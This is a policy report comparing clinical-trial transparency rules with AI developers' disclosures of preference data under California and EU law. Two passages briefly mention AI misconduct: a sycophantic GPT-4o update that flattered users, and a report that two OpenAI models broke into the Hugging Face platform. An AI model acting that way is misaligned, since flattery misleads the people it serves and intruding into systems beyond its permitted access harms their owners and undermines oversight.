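DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) made the most thorough count of compliance in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They applied the final rule's definitions to every entry in the registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) either on time or late. The on-time share stopped rising in July 2018.

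Companies did better than universities and hospitals, with about three times the odds of reporting on time after adjustment for other differences between trials. The US government did worst, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials complied far more often than those with few, which suggests that much of the failure came from poor administration. But among trials that had missed their deadline, those run by companies were more likely than others to stay unreported.

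This audit was possible because the registry lists trials with their completion dates, which lets outsiders count the missing results. Nobody keeps a comparable list of preference datasets, so researchers cannot calculate what share of them developers have published.

Earlier estimates had been lower. A 2012 study found results for 22% of trials, and one from 2015 found that sponsors had reported results for 13.4% on time and 38.3% at any point. Both studies included trials that the law did not cover, because the registry did not yet hold the information needed to exclude them, so the later figures do not prove that reporting improved. EU rules also gave sponsors 12 months to post summary results, and in 2018 Goldacre and other researchers found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials that were due.

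In the newest US figure, announced in April, FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The comparable share in 2019 was 36.2%, which suggests a modest improvement. But FDA did not publish how many studies it counted or how it chose them. On 30 March, it had sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders about over 3,000 trials.

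Late reporting also remains common among trials of successful drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded one year. Many of the sponsors may have broken no law, since trials of new products qualify for a delay.

FDA has almost never moved beyond warnings. It first sends a private letter, called a pre-notice, and it sent 232 of these between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed eight recipients (five companies, a foundation and two doctors) and no fines. FDA sent two more notices in October, to the drug companies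 Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines later petitioned FDA to impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

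FDA defends its enforcement by arguing that its letters work. Califf and colleagues called the sequence of notices "very effective" for the trials that received them, and few pre-notices led to a public notice, which is consistent with that claim. They also pointed out that FDA must first prove that a trial falls under the law, that some sponsors no longer exist, and that many misunderstand the rules. They worried that too much attention to FDA's enforcement would distract universities and companies from reporting the many trials that no law covers.

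These points help explain why FDA seldom needs to fine a sponsor it has written to, but not why it wrote to so few when DeVito and colleagues could identify 2,487 breaches from public data. The Bennett Institute, a university group, now does part of the regulator's job through *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website that tracks overdue trials and potential fines. The institute set up the site because FDA was not publishing compliance figures.

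In the United States, FDAAA allows daily fines, yet in the law's second decade well over a quarter of the covered studies still had no posted results. A law requiring AI developers to publish preference data might do no better if it set large fines but provided no staff to check compliance.

### Europe opens the regulator's files

In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, which reviews medical evidence, asked EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, for the full study reports and protocols from trials of two anti-obesity drugs. EMA refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. After the Ombudsman sided with them in 2010, EMA released the documents and adopted a general policy of giving access to such reports on request.

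The legal basis was a 2001 regulation that lets the public request documents from EU bodies. It placed the duty to release documents on EMA, so it needed no penalty for companies. A manufacturer had already submitted its report to get the drug approved. It could prevent release only by persuading EMA to withhold parts of the report or by going to court, as some later did.

When trial data is available only on request, people must know what to ask for and then wait. Campaigners wanted it published routinely instead. Their best-known example was the flu drug Tamiflu. Independent reviewers had spent years trying to obtain its full trial reports. In January 2013 Goldacre, the charity Sense about Science, the medical journal *BMJ* and others launched AllTrials, a campaign for sponsors to register every trial and report its results. GlaxoSmithKline, the defendant in the paroxetine suit, signed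 up within weeks.

EMA adopted its publication policy, Policy 0070, in October 2014. It covers applications for EU-wide approval from January 2015, and applications to extend a medicine's use from July 2015. Besides the study reports, EMA publishes the company's critical overview and detailed summary of the clinical evidence. It publishes these documents whatever the outcome, including for medicines it turned down. EMA aims to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on an application, or within 150 days of a company withdrawing one.

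The company prepares a redacted version and EMA reviews it before publishing it. Anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms of use can read the documents. Publication began in October 2016, and in the first year EMA released 54 dossiers on 50 medicines.

EMA then suspended publication in late 2018, while Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam, and later made an exception for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed publication only for medicines with new active substances that either received an opinion from its scientific committee from September 2023 onwards or were withdrawn by their makers before that stage. The first of these reports appeared in January 2024, and EMA scheduled an extension to a wider range of applications for April 2025. Researchers still have to request the reports for most medicines from the intervening years.

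EMA halted publication under Policy 0070 for nearly five years because it lacked the staff to continue during its move, not because companies defeated the policy. It could do this because the policy is its own and no law required it to find the staff.

Canada gave its system a firmer legal basis. A 2014 statute known as Vanessa's Law, after a 15-year-old who died while taking the stomach drug cisapride, gave the health minister wider powers to disclose information about medicines. Under regulations that followed in March 2019, most of the clinical information in an application no longer counts as confidential once Health Canada, the national regulator, has made its decision. Health Canada then publishes much the same documents as EMA and aims to do so within 120 days. It also accepts requests for information on medical devices and older drugs. As in Europe, the regulator publishes the documents,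 so a company can dispute redactions but cannot withhold the documents by failing to post them.

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 31 January 2022, starts much earlier in a drug's life. Sponsors must apply for permission to run a trial in the EU through a common online system that makes much of the file public, including the protocol, the authorities' assessment and decision, and any inspections. Within a year of the trial's end, the sponsor must add a summary of the results and a version for lay readers. If the trial later forms part of an application to market the drug, the full study report is due within 30 days of the decision on that application or its withdrawal. Member states set the penalties, so they differ from country to country.

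The Regulation covers trials even if the drug never comes to market, but in general only trials that take place in the EU. Policy 0070 applies wherever in the world a trial took place, but only if a company used the trial to seek EU-wide approval.

### FDA's changes in 2026

FDA holds the same kind of files as EMA. Califf and colleagues mention that FDA staff consult unpublished protocols and clinical study reports when deciding whether a trial falls under the results law. FDA has not routinely published those reports.

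That may change. In October 2026 the FDA issued *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), a nonbinding plan for the coming year. According to Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*, the agency intends to pursue publication of clinical study reports for approved applications and to test wider release of trial datasets.

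When FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Companies describe these letters selectively. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases included only 93 of FDA's 687 reasons. FDA began publishing the letters in 2025, starting with more than 200 from past years.

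FDA paused publication of complete response letters in April 2026, after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later, as Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The October plan described publishing the letters as standing practice. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that FDA appeared to have paused publication again by 12 November.

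FDA had planned to propose a rule in October that would "clarify and expand the discretion" of its commissioner to release the letters, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. A commissioner with that discretion could also stop releasing them. Staffing has been an obstacle as well as industry objections. Morrison quotes former commissioner Scott Gottlieb, who considered publishing the letters but decided against it because redaction would take too many staff.

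### Why it mattered that regulators held the files

A drug company must use its trial records to convince a regulator before it can sell a medicine, so a public body already had copies when campaigners demanded those records. Disclosure rules that did not rely on these copies covered less detailed documents.

| Rule | What gave it force | Most detailed layer reached | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
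| US registration law, 1997 | Statute without a penalty | Registration | Sponsor |
| State settlements, from 2004 | Fraud lawsuits | Summary results | Company |
| Journals' rule, 2005 | Refusal to publish | Registration | Sponsor |
| US results law, 2007, and final rule | Fines, lost grants, public notices | Summary results and protocol | Sponsor |
| EU access on request, 2010 | Public right to documents | Clinical study report | EMA |
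| Policy 0070, published from 2016 | EMA's own policy | Clinical study report | EMA |
| Canadian regulations, 2019 | Loss of confidential status | Clinical study report | Health Canada |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation, 2022 | Permission to run trials, national penalties | Clinical study report, if used to seek approval | Sponsor, through the EU system |

The later rules were also more ambitious, so time could explain part of this pattern. But even the EU Regulation, under which sponsors upload the documents themselves, requires a full study report only for trials that a company has submitted to a regulator. Disclosure in Europe has also been limited to roughly what EMA holds. EMA has traditionally judged medicines on study reports without routinely collecting the individual participant data behind them, and none of these rules requires companies to publish that data. FDA does receive patient-level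 datasets, so it can now consider releasing some.

Approval also gave companies a strong reason to report their results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements and for all 41 that were subject to them. For 32 of the 41, the results appeared within 30 days of the drug's approval. The sample is small, but its 100% reporting rate is well above the 63.8% that DeVito and colleagues found among all covered trials, many of which never supported an application.

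Holding the files also made disclosure easier for EMA to run. Drug applications follow an international format with numbered sections, so EMA could specify which sections it would publish. It can also compare a redacted report with the original, which greatly reduces the problem of undetected omissions that Shen and colleagues describe for AI training data. A regulator with no copy of a developer's preference data would have to trust the published version.

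To get study reports that regulators already held, outsiders needed a legal right to them or a regulator willing to release them. The FDA has had study reports for decades without routinely publishing them, and the EMA refused to release those it held until the Ombudsman intervened.

In the United States and the EU, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without first submitting its preference data for approval. Agencies therefore hold little of this data, and a right of access to public documents would reveal little of it. Legislators who wanted the equivalent of Policy 0070 would first have to require developers to deposit the data with a public body, and someone would have to design a format for it. They could require developers to post annotator guidelines or summary statistics without such a deposit, as Congress did with trial results, but they would then depend on developers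 to comply and on an agency to notice when they did not.

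## What AI developers disclose, by choice and by law

No agency holds developers' preference data, so outsiders learn about it only from what developers publish. Some of these disclosures are voluntary, such as technical papers and a few open datasets. An EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data since August 2025, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. Both laws cover preference data, but neither requires developers to publish their preference pairs or annotator guidelines.

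### A fall in overall openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36.

The researchers drew up a list of indicators, each with a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure, and asked 13 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents. AI agents helped find material, and a person checked everything the agents found.

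Part of the fall may come from changes to the test. For 2025, the team rewrote many of the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, and scored companies that had sent no report, whereas the 2024 edition required one. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

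The index covers preference data only in passing. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data. For each route, such as web crawling, licensing or paying people to create new data, the company should name its five main sources. Other indicators cover details of each route, including the instructions given to data workers, which would include annotator guidelines. A developer that published its guidelines in full would therefore add very little to its score out of 100. The entries can also be terse. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists "human annotation" among the ways Anthropic acquires data, a term that could cover preference labels, model answers written by people, or both.

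Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were the most open. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers do not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, one of which is training data.

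### What developers write about values and raters

The survey *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) looked more closely at post-training. Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including who chose the values the model should follow, how the developer hired and trained its raters, how many judgments it collected, and whether it published them.

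All the developers aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They seldom made clear who had chosen these aims or which should take priority when they conflicted. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT were unusually informative because they included instructions for raters on handling such conflicts.

Developers mostly explained the format of the comparisons and how they used them in training. They gave much less detail about how they selected and trained raters, how raters' backgrounds might affect the labels, where the prompts came from, and which labels they discarded. A clinical trial report with similar gaps would describe the scale for measuring recovery but not the doctors who applied it or the patients left out of the analysis.

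Chalkidis found recent documentation less open than earlier work. The main source on the first version of Claude is two research papers from 2022, because Anthropic released no other documentation. Developers may now have less to report if AI models have taken over much of the judging. Chalkidis worries instead that developers are failing to mention the people who still do this work. The survey can't settle which is true, since it relies on what the companies chose to write. It is also one person's reading of long documents in which the relevant details sometimes appear only in an appendix.

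### The public datasets

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One obstacle is that labelling companies' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data, so developers that want to release it have to negotiate that right before the work starts. The data is also expensive. Lambert's example of a small contract is about $500,000 for roughly six weeks of deliveries, and many teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has built.

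Developers and academics have nevertheless published several large preference datasets. The table gives approximate sizes.

| Dataset | Publisher | Size | Who or what judged | Link to a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic, 2022 | 170,000 comparisons | Crowd workers | Trained research models that preceded Claude |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Nvidia, 2025 | 40,000 samples | Three to five people per sample | Trained reward models that Nvidia released |
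| Dolci preference sets | Ai2, 2025 | Over 100,000 pairs per model | No human raters; mostly a larger model's answer over a smaller one's | Trained Olmo 3 |
| PRISM | Academic team, 2024 | 8,000 conversations with 21 models | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Collected for research |
| Community Alignment | Meta, 2025 | 200,000 comparisons | More than 3,000 people in five countries | Collected for research |
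| Collective alignment data | OpenAI, 2025 | 1,000 prompts, several answers each | 1,000 people | Informed changes to the Model Spec |

Dolci has the clearest link to a finished assistant, but it contains no human preferences. PRISM, Community Alignment and OpenAI's collective alignment data include information about the raters, so researchers can test whether groups of them differ, but not find out whose judgments shaped ChatGPT or Meta's assistant. HelpSteer3 comes closest to combining human judgments with a model in use, and Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data made for models. HH-RLHF is more than four years old, and Anthropic has collected many rounds of data since.

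These releases show that publishing preference pairs is technically easy, and that developers have published data that is old, made by AI models, or collected for research. They are weak evidence about whether a company could publish the current human data behind its main product without harming itself.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation about its training data on its website before it makes a system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems offered only to federal bodies.

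None of the topics is specific to human feedback, but several would reveal a good deal about it if a developer addressed them for each dataset. The fourth, on the types of data points, is the most relevant. For a dataset with labels, the law defines these as "the types of labels used". A preference dataset is labelled, so a developer who addressed this topic fully would disclose that raters had compared, ranked or scored answers.

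OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together.

| Topic in the law | What a full answer could reveal about preference data | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Which firms supplied the raters | Public data, partners' data, and information from users or "human trainers and researchers" |
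| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | Which behaviour the judgments were meant to teach | They help systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Number of pairs | "Trillions of tokens" overall |
| 4. Types of data points or labels | Whether raters compared, ranked or scored | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Little | Some data may be under copyright, some is in the public domain |
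| 6. Purchase or licensing | Whether the developer bought its labels | Some data comes through partners |
| 7. Personal information | Whether prompts contain private details | Some data may include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Little | Some data may include it |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and its purpose | Which labels the developer discarded, and why | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
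| 10. Period of collection | How old the judgments are | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. Dates of first use | When each dataset entered training | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Whether AI models wrote or judged answers | OpenAI uses it |

The phrase about "human trainers and researchers" is the only reference to human feedback, and it covers information that they "provide or generate". OpenAI doesn't mention any type of label or explain that people compare the model's answers, so only a reader who already knows how post-training works can guess that this information includes preference labels.

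Anthropic was slightly more forthcoming. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, by Johnston, reports that the company's California filing lists human preference data as one of four types of data. The filing also includes "data labeling services" among the sources Anthropic draws on continuously. It puts the size of Anthropic's datasets at "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, and an AI-detection program classified the whole document as machine-written. Johnston argues that the filing falls short of the law's minimum requirements, but adds that it may still be the best in the industry.

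*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the statute does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and that California had issued no guidance on this. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified a specific dataset, and expected other developers to copy their approach. xAI has sued to block the law. The section listing the twelve topics a summary must cover sets no penalty and names no agency to check the answers, much like the first US clinical trial registration law, passed in 1997.

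### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. *Recital 107*, which explains the purpose of the requirement, describes a summary that is comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. The summary is intended for people with rights to enforce, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as the example.

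Developers have to use the form that the Commission published in July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European advocacy group Open Future, reports that the form covers data from pre-training through fine-tuning to post-training alignment. The group had proposed that developers disclose the exact size and composition of their datasets, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, chose broad ranges.

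The ranges are too wide to show anything about preference data. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A million preference pairs, each with 1,000 tokens of prompt and answers, would add up to 1 billion tokens, at most 0.01% of the total for a developer in the top range. That developer would almost certainly tick the same box if it had used no preference data. The form has no question about how the total divides between stages of training.

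The rest of the form sorts data by origin, with sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Preference data has no separate section and could belong in several. Labels bought from a vendor might count as private third-party data or as "other". Ratings from users would be user data, and answers written by a model would be synthetic. A developer has to name a private third-party dataset only if its existence is already public, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. A general description would therefore be enough for most purchased preference labels.

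Two questions could still produce useful answers. The first is whether the developer trained on users' interactions with its products, and the second is which models, if they are on the market, generated its synthetic data. If preference labels from an AI judge count as synthetic data, a full answer to the second would name the judge, which is the nearest thing to identifying the rater.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed in Europe

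OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. The seven-page summary never mentions preference data, human feedback or reinforcement learning. The closest entry in its description of text data is "human-generated text". In the section on other sources, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve the models on many tasks, such as data representing real office work produced by experienced professionals. This could describe preference labels, but it could equally well describe sample answers or practice tasks.

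OpenAI's answers to the two more promising questions are also incomplete. It reports that it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' privacy settings, but does not say whether it uses the ratings users give. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data and adds that it used unnamed specialised models, some from third parties, for purposes that include safety. It does not say whether it also used any of these models to judge answers.

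OpenAI's filing states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This matters especially for preference data because developers usually collect new preference labels for each version. The labels behind later releases could therefore change while the summary stayed the same. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, was a later release of an existing model with a changed mix of reward signals, and a summary written at launch would not have shown that change.

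Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text, and uses the same phrase under images. Anthropic does not give the amount or the supplier, or say whether people or AI models made the judgments. It is clearer than OpenAI about user data. Chats may enter training if a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agrees to the use of their data. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. It is vaguer about synthetic data, naming types of model rather than particular models.

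Anthropic's most informative description of human feedback is in a privacy notice about model training, not in either filing. According to the notice, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The notice also mentions training the model to follow written principles. This is only an outline, without the guidelines that define "helpfulness" or any information about the reviewers. But Anthropic evidently did not consider this much secret, so both companies could have included a similar paragraph in their EU summaries without obvious harm to themselves.

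The filings provide only the most basic level of disclosure, a statement that preference data exist, and OpenAI's do not clearly provide even that. They illustrate what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. The Commission designed its form mainly to help people find out whether a developer had used their work or personal data. A developer could complete the form conscientiously without providing the information needed to determine which values a model learned.

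### Grades and enforcement

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin devised 242 measures to assess the quality of the EU summaries and applied them to each section of the form (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Each summary receives one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). After an exhaustive search, the researchers had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Many of the largest developers had released updated models since the form came out, but none of them had published a summary. In March, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not done so.

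Developers have been legally required to publish a summary for each new model since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce the rule until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect. The number of summaries grew quickly around the start of enforcement. The Trinity group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, and by early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs. This timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to get developers to publish than the legal duty had done in its year without enforcement, though other pressures may have contributed.

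The summaries have improved less in quality than in number. Typical grades in August were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and none listed the websites it had crawled. The best grades in the tracker went to small, open developers such as the French company Pleias. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's detailed assessment of Anthropic's summary, gave it C for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

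These grades are a poor guide to how much companies disclose about values. OpenAI's summary scored higher for transparency than Anthropic's, although only Anthropic's mentioned preference data. The Trinity researchers graded how well each company completed the Commission's form, which has no separate section for preference data, so mentioning it could have little effect on the grade.

The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Gemini. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and a summary for one model can sometimes cover another. They had to compile the list themselves because each developer chooses where on its website to post its summaries. OpenAI's were on a general help page, separate from its model documentation. An official register of general-purpose models, similar to ClinicalTrials.gov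 for clinical trials, would spare them this work.

The AI Office can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the office was still investigating whether developers had complied with the summary rule. The maximum fines are far larger than those the FDA can impose for missing trial results, but the FDA's record suggests that a regulator's willingness to use its powers matters more than the size of the fines.

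### A public summary compared with an approval file

A drug company has a strong reason to make its clinical study report thorough, because the regulator can delay or refuse approval if something important is missing. When EMA later publishes the report, the public benefits from detail that the company supplied to get approval.

AI developers have no such reason to write thorough summaries. They write them for the public, including copyright holders who may sue, and gain nothing by adding detail. Neither California nor the EU has to approve a summary before a developer can release its model, and a regulator has no underlying file to check the summary against unless it asks for one. These rules also don't require developers to keep their preference data. Anthropic's privacy notice lists the factors that determine how long it keeps personal data from training, including how long it needs the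 data to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior" and any limits agreed with the organisations that supplied it.

The EU can obtain more under the AI Act. Developers must also keep technical documentation, most of it confidential. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order corrections (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But the office has to know what to ask for. Gao reports that after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

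If the AI Office requested annotator guidelines or a sample of preference pairs, it would hold detailed records, as EMA did when researchers first asked it for study reports in 2007. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the 2001 regulation on public access to documents would in principle apply to these records, with exceptions for commercial interests and continuing investigations. The office would have records only from the developers it chose to question, whereas EMA receives a file with every application.

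## How trial documents are redacted, and what redacting preference data would involve

Before regulators publish trial documents, companies remove details that could identify patients, along with some commercially confidential information. Preference data would need similar redaction, because users write about themselves in prompts and raters sometimes do so when they explain their choices. Some of the answers that raters rejected could also help someone cause harm, which is rarely a problem with trial reports.

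### How EMA reviews a redaction

The procedure in EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2023) starts up to 90 days before the agency's scientific committee is due to give its opinion on a new medicine. EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company returns copies with its proposed redactions marked but still legible, so EMA's staff can read what the company wants to hide.

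For commercial redactions, the company also fills in a justification table for each document. In each row, it gives the page, section and exact words, cites the part of EMA's policy it relies on, and explains how releasing those words would harm its economic interests. It must also confirm that it has checked whether the information is already public. EMA records its decision and reasons in the last two columns. It can refuse a redaction because the information is already public, contains nothing innovative or ought to be public, or because the company's justification is insufficient or irrelevant.

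EMA announces its decisions by day 47 after receiving the proposal, and the company has a week to agree or object. The final version is due by day 74, and EMA publishes it by day 84. A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's General Court for a temporary order. While the court considers the request, EMA publishes a version with the disputed passages hidden. If a company fails to send complete documents, EMA publishes a notice of non-compliance.

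EMA has less control over personal information. The company writes an anonymisation report, which explains how it assessed the risk that someone could identify a patient, what it removed or altered, and how those changes affected the documents' usefulness. EMA comments on the report but does not formally assess the individual redactions.

In the published documents, a black box with a red "CCI" label covers commercial information, and a light blue box labelled "PPD" covers protected personal data. Readers can therefore see where text is missing and on what grounds. EMA also publishes the anonymisation report, but not the completed justification tables, so readers don't learn why it accepted a particular commercial redaction.

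Health Canada also discusses redactions with the manufacturer and makes the final decision (KPBS, 2019). In *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada*, Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues (2021) describe Health Canada's definition of confidential information as narrow. The agency protects clinical information only if the company did not rely on it to support the proposed use of the drug, or if it describes tests or methods that only the manufacturer uses. Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency share a template for anonymisation reports, and a company can ask them to review one set of documents jointly.

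### What companies removed in the first year

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers redactions in the first 54 dossiers. Companies made 454 proposals for commercial redactions across 28 of them. EMA accepted 109 (24%) and refused 345. It found the justification insufficient in 216 of the refused proposals and the information already public in 172, about half. Some proposals failed on both grounds.

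Of the redactions EMA accepted, 39 covered a product's exact composition, 24 covered laboratory methods and 18 covered plans for future development. Few readers would need this information to judge whether a medicine works. The accepted redactions affected 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or 0.01%.

That percentage leaves out personal information, where the losses were greater.

| | Commercial information | Personal information |
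|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | EMA, unless a court intervenes | The company, after EMA's comments |
| Dossiers with redactions | 19 of 54 | At least 41 of 54 |
| Extent | Text on 134 pages | Case narratives removed in full in 27 dossiers |

Privacy is a stronger reason for redaction than most commercial claims, so a difference is unsurprising. But EMA also reviewed every proposed commercial redaction and rejected three quarters of them. The industry association EFPIA had suggested that EMA review commercial redactions only when someone requested a document. Under that system, many of the 345 unjustified redactions would probably have stayed in place until a reader challenged them.

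The work of reviewing redactions has grown since. EMA published 3,279 documents in the first year and 5,370 in 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. TranspariMED's *Comparing regulatory transparency in Europe, the United States and Canada* summarises a comparison that found EMA, Health Canada and FDA all made only "minimal" redactions to clinical study reports.

### Redactions that nobody reviewed

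Companies seem to hide more when no regulator checks what they delete. For *Redactions in protocols for drug trials* (2018), Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche used Danish freedom of information law to request protocols that a research ethics committee had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. Of 34 protocols for commercial trials, 17 arrived with redactions and nine without. Companies refused access to five, and documents were missing for the other three. Of 36 non-commercial protocols, 34 had no redactions, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*.

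The redactions were most common in the sections where earlier research had found serious problems with published trials. They covered how the trial defined its outcomes, detected side effects and handled missing data, and when the company could stop it early. Marquardsen and colleagues could not identify a legitimate reason for the redactions. Companies varied widely in what they hid, even within one company, which suggests they had no settled view of what was confidential.

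Gillies O'Bryan-Tear, who works part-time in the industry, defended the companies in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors*. O'Bryan-Tear said that regulators see every protocol and that companies unused to such requests had probably erred on the side of caution. A company might also have good reason to hide the assumptions behind its sample size, which reveal how large an effect it expects. But O'Bryan-Tear saw no reason to redact the methods for collecting side effects, which are standard across the industry. Caution explains the inconsistency better than a plan to conceal misconduct, but readers lose the same information in either case.

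The Danish study covered one country and six months, but redaction has also become more common in protocols published with journal articles. *Projecting complete redaction of clinical trial protocols (RAPTURE)*, by Bomze, Goldstein and Meirson, examined 268 protocols for large, late-stage trials in leading medical journals. None of the protocols from 2010 had redactions, compared with 60.8% of those from 2021.

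Regulators can fail to check redactions even when they have the full document. *The emerging transparency paradigm for clinical trials in Europe* (Sharma, Price and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, sponsors decide for themselves what is commercially confidential, with guidance from EMA. They can upload a redacted version of a document for the public and a full one for the authorities. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reported whole pages redacted on the EU's trials portal and concern that member states were not pushing back.

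### Missing accounts of harm

A case narrative is a short account of what happened to one patient, usually someone who died or had a serious side effect. It may describe when the symptoms began, what other drugs the patient took and whether they recovered after stopping treatment. Reviewers use these details to judge whether the drug caused the harm.

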